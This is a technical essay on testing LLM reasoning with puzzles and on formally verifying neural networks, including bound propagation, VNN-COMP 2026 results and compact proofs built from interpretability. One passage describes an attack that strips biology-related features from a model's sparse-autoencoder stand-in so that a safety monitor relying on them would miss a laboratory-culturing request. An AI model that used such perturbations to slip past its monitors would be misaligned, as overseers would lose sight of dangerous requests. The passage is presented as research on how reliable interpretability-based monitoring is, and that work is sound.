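A sharp fall in accuracy does not require a sudden change in how the model works. Suppose a model gets each move of the Tower of Hanoi right with probability 0.99, independently of the others, and never recovers from a mistake. Its chance of a perfect solution is 0.99 raised to the number of moves:

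| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% |

In the Tower of Hanoi, the model's accuracy on each move stays the same, but each extra disk doubles the length of the solution. Its accuracy on whole puzzles therefore drops sharply as disks are added.

Real models don't behave exactly this way. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake within 50 moves with 12 disks, but made more than 100 correct moves with 10. Shojaee and colleagues also ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero to remove random choices, and its accuracy still collapsed. This is a weaker objection, because the most probable move can still be wrong at temperature zero.

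In River Crossing, the number of moves does not predict difficulty well. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which take nearly 200 crossings. These puzzles have a simple solution in which two pairs repeatedly cross and one pair returns, so no actor is ever separated from their agent. The model did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work. It had little trouble with a boat for two, at sizes where most of the models Apple tested a few months earlier had failed.

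### How newer models do

Later models can solve harder puzzles. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine kinds of puzzle at increasing difficulty. Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically broke down between levels 1 and 3 on puzzles with many constraints or steps. GPT-5 Pro reached level 5 or 6 on most of the puzzles, and Gemini 3 Pro was second best. Models got furthest on the Tower of Hanoi, whose solution repeats the same pattern at every size.

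The older planning tests are now nearly solved. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini-3-flash, working without help, averaged about 97% on four sets of PlanBench problems, including Mystery Blocksworld. GPT-5.4 did much worse alone, but it scored 100% on three of the sets and over 90% on the fourth when used with a system that translated the problems into PDDL and passed them to a conventional planner.

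Other puzzles remained difficult. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (Waugh, 2026) uses 300 pencil-and-paper puzzles, each with one solution, and can check every intermediate position. GPT-5.2 solved 20.2% in a single response and 56.0% when it could check its position while solving. Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0.3% to 30.0%. On average, models got much more feedback than those Apple tested, and a typical attempt took 29 turns and 17 minutes.

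Letting a model run code makes an even clearer difference. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested Sol 5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 on generated problems based on logic circuits. Without tools, Sol solved all ten of the shallowest problems and Opus solved six, but both collapsed on much deeper ones. When they could run code, both solved all ten and did far better on the deeper problems. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are newer than all the models in these studies.

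Whether tools should be allowed depends on what the test is for. Someone who needs a correct plan has no reason to forbid them. Shojaee and colleagues wanted to measure reasoning, and compared allowing tools to allowing software in an exam on integration by hand. They also objected that programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data. This is a fair criticism of Lawsen's experiment, in which several models wrote a correct program for the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. The puzzle is a standard programming exercise, so a model could have recalled the program. Lawsen also ran too few trials to estimate a success rate reliably.

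### From failed variants to "no reasoning"

The Apple papers attribute the models' failures to pattern matching instead of reasoning. A reply to the 2025 paper, *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, calls it a "classic blunder" to overlook mundane explanations in favour of a more interesting hypothesis. In these experiments the mundane explanations included larger numbers, ambiguous questions and puzzles with no solution.

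The same inference would count against people. Communications of the ACM's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* is sympathetic to Apple's conclusion but concedes that many people make mistakes with eight disks. It answers that we invented computers to do such things reliably. Unreliability is a good reason to be disappointed in a product, but it doesn't show that the product can't reason, since people who lose track of the disks can still reason.

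Success doesn't settle the question either. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) found that Gemini 3 Pro maintained its performance on disguised block-stacking problems, and presented this as strong evidence of genuine reasoning about their structure. The result is evidence against reliance on familiar wording, but the model could have learned to recognise the underlying structure, which some people would call reasoning and others a more abstract kind of pattern matching. Further tests can help decide between these two hypotheses only if they predict different scores.

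### What generated tests leave out

Changing the numbers in a test's questions guards against memorised answers, but a model can still raise its score by training on similar questions. Mondorf and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on versions of questions that it had got wrong, then tested it on templates that it had not seen in training. Its accuracy rose from 69.3% to between 72.9% and 83.0%, with the largest gain from the hardest examples. A developer could therefore raise a model's score by training it on millions of generated school problems, without using any test questions. The model would be better at problems of this type, but it might not improve on others.

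Exact grading also limits what these tests can cover. Shojaee and colleagues acknowledge that their puzzles cover only a narrow part of reasoning, and that it may not be possible to check each step precisely in less structured problems. Proof assistants extend exact grading to advanced mathematics, but no simulator exists for grading legal advice or the tact of an email.

Better-designed tests can narrow down the cause of a failure. *LEAD* (2026) supplies the winning strategy for the Tower of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping, so the model doesn't have to discover it. The model must write down each move and the resulting position. If it picks the wrong move from a correct position, it has misapplied the strategy. If the move is right but the new position is wrong, it has lost track of the pieces. These mistakes can be distinguished with the simulator, but we have to look inside the network to find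 out why the model made them.

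## Symbolic execution and proof applied to the network itself

A trained neural network with fixed weights is a program made of additions, multiplications and a few simple functions, so King's symbolic execution can run on it. Each ReLU unit acts as an IF statement, because it is either on or off.

### From a network to constraints

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. One ReLU unit receives y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and outputs z₁. Another receives y₂ = x₁ − x₂ and outputs z₂. The network's output is z₁ + z₂. To ask whether the output can exceed 2.5, we write the network and the violation as constraints:

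- −1 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1
- y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂
- either y₁ ≥ 0 and z₁ = y₁, or y₁ < 0 and z₁ = 0
- either y₂ ≥ 0 and z₂ = y₂, or y₂ < 0 and z₂ = 0
- z₁ + z₂ > 2.5

Everything here is linear except the two "either/or" lines. Choosing one side of each leaves an easy linear problem, and two units give four of them. If both units are on, the output is y₁ + y₂ = 2x₁, which is at most 2. If only one is on, the output is x₁ + x₂ or x₁ − x₂, again at most 2. If both are off, it is 0. The output stays below 2.5 in every case, so the property holds for all of the infinitely many inputs.

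With a limit of 1.5 instead, the case with both units on has a solution, such as x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, where the output is 2.

The same constraints can be used for concolic testing and for verification. Concolic testing solves them one case at a time to generate new inputs that might fail. Verification has to rule out every case to prove that no failing input exists. If time runs out, a tester still has the failures found so far, but a verifier that has ruled out three of four cases has not proved the property. With n units there can be 2ⁿ cases, and because the verification problem is NP-complete, no known method is fast on every network.

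### Concolic testing

The word "concolic" combines "concrete" and "symbolic". The tool runs the network on a concrete input and records the condition at each branch. It then reverses one condition, keeps the ones before it, and uses a solver to find an input that satisfies them all. In the small network, the input (0.5, 0) turns both units on. Reversing the second condition, x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, might give (0, 0.5), which turns the second unit off. The tool runs the network on the new input, checks the output and repeats.

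DeepConcolic, which Youcheng Sun and colleagues published in 2018, was the first tool to apply concolic testing to neural networks. It was designed mainly to achieve coverage, such as a set of tests that together switch on every unit. But a test can switch on a new unit without changing the network's answer.

In *Influence-Guided Concolic Testing of Transformer Robustness*, Hong, Yang and colleagues (2025) searched directly for inputs that change a network's answer. Their tool, PyCT, works on transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, but the ones they tested classify images. A transformer's attention layers score how relevant each token is to every other token. The softmax function then takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, which gives positive weights that add up to 1.

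The solver's constraints can't include exponentials, so PyCT replaces them with their values from the current run. The branches in attention come mostly from a loop that finds the largest score in each row. In a toy example, the input contains a number v, which starts at 2, and the run takes the branch where 12 is less than 6v + 6. The solver returns v = −3, which makes this condition false and changes the model's answer from class 9 to class 8. Because the substituted exponentials are only approximate, PyCT reruns the original model on each candidate before reporting it.

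A run produces far more branches than the solver can try. PyCT tries influential branches first, identifying them with SHAP, a method for estimating how much each part of a model contributes to its output. It also favours short paths, which are easier to solve.

Hong and colleagues tried the tool on 100 test images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. The tool could change one of the 3,072 numbers in each image and had 900 seconds to do it. They compared the tool with differential evolution, a search method that sees only the model's outputs. The table shows how often each method changed the model's answer.

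| Model | Parameters | PyCT | Differential evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 1 layer | 395,609 | 46% | 4% |
| Transformer, 2 layers | 396,769 | 54% | 8% |
| Transformer, 8 blocks | 108,262 | 40% | 9% |
| ResNet18 | 11.2 million | 85% | 21% |
| VGG16 | 15.0 million | 75% | 33% |

With a longer time limit of 1,800 seconds on the two-layer transformer, ranking the branches raised the success rate only from 56% to 60%, but it cut the median time from 468 to 230 seconds. Putting random values in the same position worked on only 1–5% of images, so the solver's choice of values mattered.

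The comparison is still weak because differential evolution can't use the network's internals, and Hong and colleagues didn't test an attack that uses the network's gradients. The task is also small enough for brute force. Ordinary images store each colour value as one of 256 levels, so there are only 3,072 × 256 = 786,432 images to try, and a graphics card could run a network this small on all of them in minutes. Constraint solving should be more useful when many inputs can change at once, but this experiment didn't cover that case.

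### Interval bounds and linear bounds

A verifier starts from a property of the form "for every input x in the region X, the output f(x) satisfies the condition ψ". The most common such property is local robustness, where X contains every input within a distance ε of some known input, and ψ is that the network assigns them all the same class.

Large networks have too many cases to solve one by one, so most verifiers start with bound propagation, which computes bounds that contain every possible output. The simplest form uses intervals, giving each number in the network a lower and an upper bound. To find the lower bound of a weighted sum, the verifier uses the lower bound of every input with a positive weight and the upper bound of every input with a negative weight.

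In the small network, y₁ and y₂ both lie in [−2, 2], so adding the intervals puts y₁ + y₂ in [−4, 4]. This range is sound but too wide, because the intervals don't record that both sums use the same x₂. For y₁ + y₂ to reach 4, x₂ would have to be 1 in the sum for y₁ and −1 in the sum for y₂. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) explain this with the same two sums in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*. Errors of this kind build up from layer to layer.

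Linear bounds keep that record because they express each limit as a formula in the original inputs. The best-known method, CROWN, works backwards from the output, substituting one layer at a time. Here it gets y₁ + y₂ = (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁, which gives the exact range, [−2, 2].

A ReLU unit bends at zero, so CROWN encloses it between two straight lines. If the unit's input y ranges from l to u, with l negative and u positive, then

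λy ≤ ReLU(y) ≤ u(y − l)/(u − l)

where λ is any slope from 0 to 1. A refinement called α-CROWN adjusts these slopes, neuron by neuron, to get the tightest result. For inputs in [−2, 2], the upper line is y/2 + 1. The output of the small network is therefore at most (y₁ + y₂)/2 + 2 = x₁ + 2, which is at most 3.

Intervals alone would give an upper bound of 4, and the true maximum is 2. The output therefore stays below 2.5, but neither method can prove this or has found a violation, so the verifier has to return "unknown".

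### Branch and bound

When the bounds are too loose, the verifier can split the problem and bound each part separately. Suppose it splits on the sign of y₁:

- If y₁ < 0, the first unit outputs 0 and the second at most y₂/2 + 1, so the output is at most 2.
- If y₁ ≥ 0, the first unit outputs exactly y₁. The bound is y₁ + y₂/2 + 1 = 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1, which can still reach 3.

The second part needs another split, on the sign of y₂. If y₂ ≥ 0, the output is 2x₁, and if y₂ < 0, it is x₁ + x₂. Both are at most 2, which completes the proof.

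The verifier needed three final cases instead of four. The saving is trivial here, but in a network with hundreds of units, one good bound near the start can rule out an enormous number of cases at once. In the worst case, the verifier still has to check nearly all the cases. Given unlimited time, the procedure is complete, because each split removes one bend until only linear problems remain.

### Reluplex and the aircraft networks

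The first major result was Reluplex, published by Guy Katz and colleagues in 2017. It adapted the simplex method, a standard way of solving linear problems, to postpone case splits and often avoid them. They tested it on ACAS Xu, a prototype system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions.

ACAS Xu uses 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU units in six layers and about 13,000 parameters. The five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading and the two speeds. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to the left and right, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score. One of the ten properties is that "clear of conflict" never has the lowest score when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Another sets a limit on the "clear of conflict" score when the other aircraft is far away and much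 slower.

Four of the properties apply to all 45 networks and six apply to one network each, which makes 186 problems. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The annual verification competition still uses these problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools now solve all of them, each within about two minutes. The property holds in 139 cases, and in the other 47 the tools found inputs that violate it.

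The specifications were fairly easy to write because the inputs are physical quantities, so "straight ahead and approaching" becomes a few inequalities on angles and distances. Nobody knows how to write "a request for medical advice" as inequalities on a language model's inputs.

### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP 2026 compared 13 tools on rented machines of equal cost. A tool earned 10 points for proving a true property or finding a real counterexample, earned nothing for running out of time, and lost 150 points for a wrong answer. The organisers then scaled the points so that every benchmark counted equally.

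Often nobody knows the right answer beforehand. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to supply the input that causes it, and the organisers run the network on that input. This catches false reports of violations, but it catches a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. A few benchmarks therefore include problems with known answers, some with counterexamples designed to be hard to find.

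The winner was α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics card and checks thousands of cases in parallel. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The table gives the winner's results on some of the benchmarks.

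| Benchmark | Task | Parameters | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | Classify sentences | 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | Advise aircraft | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| ViT | Classify images with a transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 | Classify images | 2.5–3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| VGGNet16 | Classify images | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

α,β-CROWN solved every problem on VGGNet16, the largest network, but failed on more than a third of those for vision transformers about 1,800 times smaller. The difficulty depends as much on the region of inputs being checked as on the size of the network. Some of the VGGNet16 properties let only one pixel change, which leaves most of the network's units with no uncertainty about whether they are on. The transformer problems allow a small change to every pixel, and the designers had removed the problems that a basic method could already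 prove. The 94% therefore depends on which problems the organisers chose to include, and it doesn't measure the share of useful properties that verifiers can settle.

Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. I would not call this a breakthrough yet, because the benchmark's designers had also removed the problems with known counterexamples, so a tool that always answered "proved" would probably have got the same score. ACT solved only 49 of the 200 CIFAR-100 problems and gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks.

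Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, had at least one answer marked as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample. Agate had 955 such answers, largely because of a late bug in the code that wrote out its counterexamples. As with the hardware checkers that Donaldson tested, software that implements a sound method can still be unsound. The organisers hope eventually to require tools to output their proofs, so that a separate program can check them.

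In the safeNLP benchmark, a language model called Sentence-BERT turns each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A small network with 128 hidden units then classifies the embedding, for example as a question about whether the user is talking to a robot. The proofs cover this small network but not Sentence-BERT. Such proofs could still be useful for a filter placed in front of a chatbot, but the properties held in only 418 of the 1,080 cases.

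### Why attention is hard to bound

An ordinary layer multiplies uncertain values by fixed weights, so bounds are easy to propagate through it. Attention multiplies uncertain values by each other, because the score between two tokens is a sum of products q · k, where both q and k depend on the input.

The surface z = qk is shaped like a saddle, and a linear bound is a flat sheet lying above or below it. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, start from two such sheets. If q and k both range over [−1, 1], the upper ones are

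qk ≤ q − k + 1 and qk ≤ −q + k + 1

At q = 1 and k = −1, the product is −1. The second sheet also gives −1, but the first gives 3. At q = −1 and k = 1, the two sheets swap values. Taking the lower sheet at every point would give a much tighter bound, but the result has a fold, so it is not linear. Keeping both options for every product would make the number of combinations grow exponentially.

Liu and colleagues noticed that the lower of two values a and b equals a − ReLU(a − b). The fold is therefore another ReLU unit, and the usual straight-line bounds work on it. These bounds give a weighted average of the two sheets, with a weight α for each product. Their tool, BuFFeT, has a quick version that sets each α to 0 or 1 by a rule, and a slower version that adjusts all the weights together by gradient descent until it finds a proof or runs out of time.

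Softmax is also hard to bound because its exponentials are nonlinear and each weight depends on every score in the row through the shared denominator. The network then multiplies these weights by a third set of uncertain values, so any looseness in the score bounds is multiplied again. The next layer starts from these wider ranges.

The tests used models that classify reviews as positive or negative. Eight were transformers with one to six layers and a width of 512, and two were versions of TinyBERT, a compact language model with four layers. Each model had 140 tasks, each of which perturbed one word and searched for the largest ε at which the tool could prove that the classification stays the same.

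With one layer, BuFFeT did about as well as the previous best method. With six layers, its slower version proved robustness for an ε up to 3.6 times as large, and for TinyBERT up to about 2.7 times as large. On one dataset, the slower version averaged 16 minutes per task for the six-layer model, while the older method averaged 11 seconds. The faster version took 13 seconds but gave a smaller improvement. The growing advantage with depth shows how much precision the older bounds lost at each layer.

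### Memory and the gap to current models

Bound propagation also needs a lot of memory. The standard software keeps a network's weights and the coefficients of its linear bounds on a single graphics card. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested an artificial network with one hidden layer and just over a billion weights. The weights take up about 4 gigabytes, but memory use peaked at 26.8 gigabytes during verification.

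Splitting both the weights and the coefficients between two cards halved peak memory use, but for deeper networks it forced the software to use intervals in some places. The resulting bounds differed from the normal ones by up to 5.6 for a four-layer network and by up to 792 for a six-layer network, which makes the six-layer bounds useless. Splitting only the stored weights left the bounds identical and reduced memory use by 34–39% on wide networks. During branch and bound, however, the adjustable slopes for each neuron used the most memory, so splitting the weights doesn't solve the problem.

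The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) reports that methods of this kind had handled networks with up to a million neurons, mostly for small changes to images. Large language models remain far out of reach. TinyBERT has roughly 14.5 million parameters, and about two-thirds of those are a table of word embeddings that the proofs skip. The companies behind the strongest models don't publish their sizes, but Kimi K2, an open model from 2025, has about a trillion parameters, around 70,000 times as many as TinyBERT.

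Researchers have applied verifiers to parts of larger models. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) checked how closely simpler replacement networks match single layers of models with up to two billion parameters. They write that verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model", so they built each layer's input region separately, without proving that it contains every output the earlier layers could produce. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes how to carry certificates through the layers of models on the scale of GPT-2 (124 million parameters in its smallest version), with some loss of precision at softmax and the activation functions. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) proves properties of a modified GPT-2 in which a short program replaces one mechanism, and states that this "does not verify unmodified GPT-2".

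The gap between verifying a review classifier and verifying a chatbot is larger than their parameter counts suggest. The classifier chooses between two answers, while a chatbot's response may take a thousand steps, each with tens of thousands of possible tokens. A proof about the next token covers only one of those steps. If two tokens are possible at some step, the verifier has to follow both.

### Regions that are not sets of sentences

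The proofs about TinyBERT cover all points within a distance ε of a word's embedding. Almost all of these points correspond to no word, so no user could produce them by typing. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such a region may contain few meaningful words, which limits the practical value of the result. A good paraphrase may also lie far outside the region, especially if it changes the word order or the number of words.

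A proof for such a region can therefore be correct without covering the rewordings that people use. A counterexample can also be misleading. If the network fails at a point halfway between "good" and "great", the property is false as stated, but the network may still handle both words correctly.

Building the region from real rewordings helps. In safeNLP, each region is the smallest box around the embeddings of many altered versions of a sentence. Ladner and Althoff take the synonyms of each word, fill in the space between their embeddings, and allow every combination across the sentence. A proof for this region covers every listed synonym, but it must also cover all the points in between, so it may fail even when the network handles every real sentence correctly. Some of the 662 counterexamples in safeNLP may be points that match no real sentence.

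For changes to a single word, ordinary testing is better than proof. TinyBERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 tokens, so 30,000 runs would show the effect of replacing a given token with each of the others. The result would be exact and would involve only real tokens. Proof becomes worthwhile when many words can change together. Ten words with five options each give almost ten million sentences, and thirty words give more than 10²⁰.

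The property may also be false. Ladner and Althoff found that replacing one word with a synonym changed GPT-2's next token 21% of the time. No verifier could prove that the token stays the same in those cases. Some of the changes may be harmless, since a different word can lead to a different continuation, in which case the specification is too strict.

### Real numbers and computer arithmetic

The constraints at the start of this section treat x₁ and x₂ as real numbers, and most verification methods do the same, but computers round the results of arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the format can't represent 100,000,001. Doing the subtraction first gives 1. A network adds up thousands of products, in an order that can depend on the hardware, the software and how many requests it processes together.

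A proof over the real numbers may therefore fail to hold for the network as it runs. If the correct class scores only a millionth higher than another class in exact arithmetic, rounding could reverse the result. Rounding can also introduce errors into the verifier's calculations, unless the verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up.

VNN-COMP had to change its rules because of this. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the specification's limits by a small tolerance, so two tools could give opposite answers to the same problem and both be right, one about the original property and the other about the relaxed one. In 2026, a counterexample's input had to satisfy the limits exactly, and the organisers ran it on a fixed version of the software. If the output fell short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still got its points, but the result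 could not count against a tool that claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, since the organisers' run also rounds.

One remedy is to prove that the correct answer's score exceeds every other score by more than the largest possible rounding error. Some verifiers also account for rounding directly, as PyRAT does when it runs on a CPU. Both approaches are harder for language models, which often run in 16-bit or 8-bit formats to save memory. These formats produce much larger rounding errors, so a proof needs a larger margin.

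## Proofs based on an account of how the network works

The verifiers described so far work from a network's weights, without any account of what the network has learned to do. Someone who knows the network's algorithm can leave most cases unchecked, because the algorithm explains why the network gets them right. Dijkstra recommended this kind of reasoning for ordinary programs. For a trained network, someone must first work out the algorithm from the weights, which is the aim of mechanistic interpretability.

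### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) introduced this approach in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using a simple task. They trained 151 small transformers, each from different random starting weights, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each model has a single attention head and none of the ReLU layers that usually follow attention. On average, the models get 99.92% of sequences right.

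The theorems have the form "this model's accuracy over all possible sequences is at least b". Unlike local robustness theorems, they cover every input. Each proof consists of a program that computes b from the weights and a mathematical argument that the program never returns more than the true accuracy. The proof's length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations the program needs.

The researchers found that the models attend mostly to the largest number and copy what they attend to. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number 1 smaller, so in the sequence 50, 49, 49, 49 the 50 gets about 53% of the attention. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but the largest number is that small in only one sequence in 7,000.

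### Shorter proofs and weaker bounds

The brute-force proof runs the model on all 64⁴ sequences, or about 16.8 million. A shorter proof uses the fact that attention adds up contributions from each number. On the sequence 50, 12, 31, 20, the model gives a wrong answer if the contributions towards that answer outweigh those towards 50. Two copies of whichever number, 12 or 31, contributes more to the wrong answer would contribute at least as much as one of each. So if the model is right with two 12s and with two 31s, it is also right on the original sequence. The proof therefore needs to check only sequences with at most three different numbers, and it assumes the worst-case order for them. The number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, so Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof.

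They also wrote 100 sub-cubic proofs, which rely on more of the account, bringing the total to 102 strategies. Since the head pays little attention to small numbers, a proof can treat all numbers well below the maximum as one case and assume the worst case for them. The table shows the average results for K = 4, where K is how many numbers the model reads.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proven accuracy |
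|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ (141 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick | 2²¹ (2 million) | 34.9% |

The averaging trick addresses a problem that also affects interval bounds. Suppose one part of a network contributes −y and another contributes y plus a tiny amount that depends on something else, with y between 0 and 10. The total is always close to 0, but bounding the parts separately gives a minimum of about −10, because the first part is lowest at y = 10 and the second at y = 0. The trick moves the average effect of y from the second part into the first, where it cancels the −y. Knowing where to apply it requires knowing which quantities vary a lot and which hardly vary.

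The brute-force figure is somewhat inflated because it treats the model as a black box. Storing intermediate results, as the cubic proof does, would reduce the computation for the exhaustive check by a factor of thousands. No such saving would make exhaustive checking practical for longer sequences. For models that find the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, 2⁷⁰ times as many as training GPT-3. The cubic proof took under two minutes and established an average accuracy of at least 88.4%.

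Proving that the average accuracy is at least 88.4% is an achievement, but sampling gives a better figure for less work. Gross and colleagues used sampling to estimate the true accuracy on 20 numbers at 99.5%. The inputs in the theorem come from a known distribution, so the usual worry about testing on the wrong inputs doesn't apply. Someone who only wants to know the average accuracy therefore has little use for the proof.

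The proofs are more useful as a test of the explanation. If an account leaves something out, the proof has to assume the worst case for it, which lowers the bound. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to grade any account of a network's mechanism for accuracy and simplicity. The 151 models provide some evidence that this works. One type of sub-cubic proof assumes that attention depends on a single pattern, the size of the number. The bound tended to be tighter when that pattern described a model's attention more completely, although even for the proofs with the clearest trend, this explained only 41% of the variation between models.

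### Structureless error

Even in this tiny model, the account is not exact. The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices, and describing their product as a single pattern introduces only a small error. Computing that product takes time, so Gross and colleagues tried to shorten the proof by simplifying each matrix separately. Each simplification also introduced a small error, but they could not explain how the four errors combine, so the proof had to assume the worst combination. This made the error bound orders of magnitude larger than the actual error and the accuracy bound worthless.

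They call this structureless error, because what remains after the explanation looks like noise. A hundred errors of size 0.01 with random signs usually add up to about 0.1, but in the worst case they add up to 1. If each of four stages made the bound ten times too large in this way, the final bound would be 10,000 times too large. A current language model has dozens of layers, each with several stages.

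More interpretability research may not fix this. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why random errors don't build up. A network may work because thousands of small errors happen to cancel, and the only way to prove that they cancel may be to do the full calculation.

One possible solution is to assume that errors without known structure behave like independent noise, and then calculate the typical case instead of the worst case. This could give much tighter figures, but they would be estimates, not proofs. The assumption is also weakest in the cases that matter most for safety, because an attacker would look for inputs on which the errors add up instead of cancelling out.

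### Checking readable stand-ins

Researchers can't describe a large language model as completely as Gross and colleagues described theirs. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers commonly train a second network to stand in for part of the model. The stand-in has many more units, called features, but only a few are active at a time. Researchers give each feature a label, such as "mold growth". One kind of stand-in, the sparse autoencoder, reconstructs the values passing between layers. Another, the transcoder, imitates the part of a layer that processes each token separately. An explanation based on these labels applies to the model only if the stand-in matches the model.

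Ladner and Althoff first tested how stable the labels are. They took the 20 most active features for a word, changed the sentence around the word, and looked for the largest change in the list. They measured the overlap between the two lists with the Jaccard index, which is the number of features in both lists divided by the number in at least one. The table shows roughly how many of the original 20 features remained, calculated from their results for sparse autoencoders, averaged over layers.

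| Model | One synonym | Synonyms for all earlier content words | Full rephrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 11 | 6 | 5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 18 | 15 | 14 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 16 | 13 | 12 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 12 | 12 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 13 | 9 | 7 |

An attack finds one bad case, so the true worst case could be lower. But a change in the features does not always come from the stand-in. The model itself may process the new sentence differently, and GPT-2 often predicts a different next token when a single word is replaced with a synonym.

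In their most striking example, a sentence asks how someone could culture a sample with laboratory equipment, and the active features of Gemma 2 2B's stand-in include several about biology. An attack that allows only swaps such as "somebody" for "someone" removes all the biology features from the top eight, so a safety monitor that relied on them would miss the request. But the attack searched the space between the internal states that the real sentences produce, so the example doesn't show that a user could fool the monitor with typed text.

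A stand-in that always activated the same harmless features would be perfectly stable but useless, so Ladner and Althoff also measured how far each stand-in can differ from the model. They subtracted one output from the other and used a verifier to compute an upper bound on the largest difference in any coordinate over a region around the input. An attack on the same region gave a lower bound, so the true maximum lies between the two.

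On GPT-2, the verified bound for the sparse autoencoder at layer 1 was below 1, about as large as the changes the altered sentences caused in the model's own values. The match got worse in later layers. Loose bounds can't be the whole explanation, because the differences found by attack also grew. Transcoders generally did worse than autoencoders because they have a harder function to imitate.

Ladner and Althoff then retrained the layer-6 autoencoder to keep the verified difference small. This tightened the bound by about 90% and cut the average number of active features by 81%, to 13.9. Yet the verifier could prove for only two or three of the top 20 features that they would stay in the top 20 throughout the region. This result is slightly better than it sounds, because only about 14 features are active on average and so the top 20 usually includes some inactive ones, but two or three is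 still too few for an auditor to rely on.

Each of these checks covers one layer, because verifiers can't yet handle the whole model. Ladner and Althoff propose to join the layers by proving that everything one block can output lies inside the region already verified for the next. The regions are currently too small for this, by a factor of five at layer 6 of GPT-2. Enlarging them would loosen the bounds, so the gap may be harder to close than it appears. They acknowledge that even with a complete chain, a stand-in may have no feature for some dangerous behaviour, so an auditor would never see it.

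### From one input to its neighbourhood

Researchers can study attention heads without a stand-in because they can read directly which tokens a head attends to. But most published findings about attention heads come from looking at one input at a time. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* tests whether such findings hold throughout a small region around each input.

Earlier research had classified two heads in the first layer of GPT-2, 0.1 and 0.10, as duplicate-token heads, which attend from a repeated word back to its first occurrence. On 60 sentences with a repeated name, head 0.10 did this every time and head 0.1 did it 36 times. The researchers then let every coordinate of the input embeddings vary by up to 0.0005 and tried to prove that each head's main target stays the same. They succeeded on all 60 sentences for head 0.10, but on only one for head 0.1.

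The paper overstates its case in describing this difference as invisible when looking at single inputs, because the result of 60 against 36 already suggested it. The certificates do show that head 0.1's behaviour is fragile even where it looks correct, but the regions are tiny. Changes of 0.001 to 0.002, larger than the one that separated the two heads, are only 3–7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so the regions contain no other sentence.

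The method also loses precision in larger models. The table compares the share of cases in which the method certified a head's main target with the share in which an attack failed to change the target. The second figure is an upper bound on the share of cases in which no attack could change the target.

| Model and layer | Allowed change | Certified | Attack failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny, second layer | 0.002 | 92.5% | 95.0% |
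| GPT-2, first layer | 0.001 | 70.2% | 72.7% |
| GPT-2, second layer | 0.001 | 47.9% | 78.1% |
| GPT-2 medium, second layer | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 90.9% |

"Certified" is too strong a word beyond the first layer, because the calculation includes an error term that the researchers estimated by sampling and then multiplied by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. They found no counterexample in 450 trials, which is good evidence but not proof.

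*Certified Circuits* (2026) offers a narrower guarantee. A circuit is the part of a network that carries out a particular task, and methods for finding circuits can give different results on slightly different data. The paper's framework proves that the circuit it reports would stay the same after a limited number of edits to the dataset. The guarantee does not cover how the model behaves.

### The change of priorities

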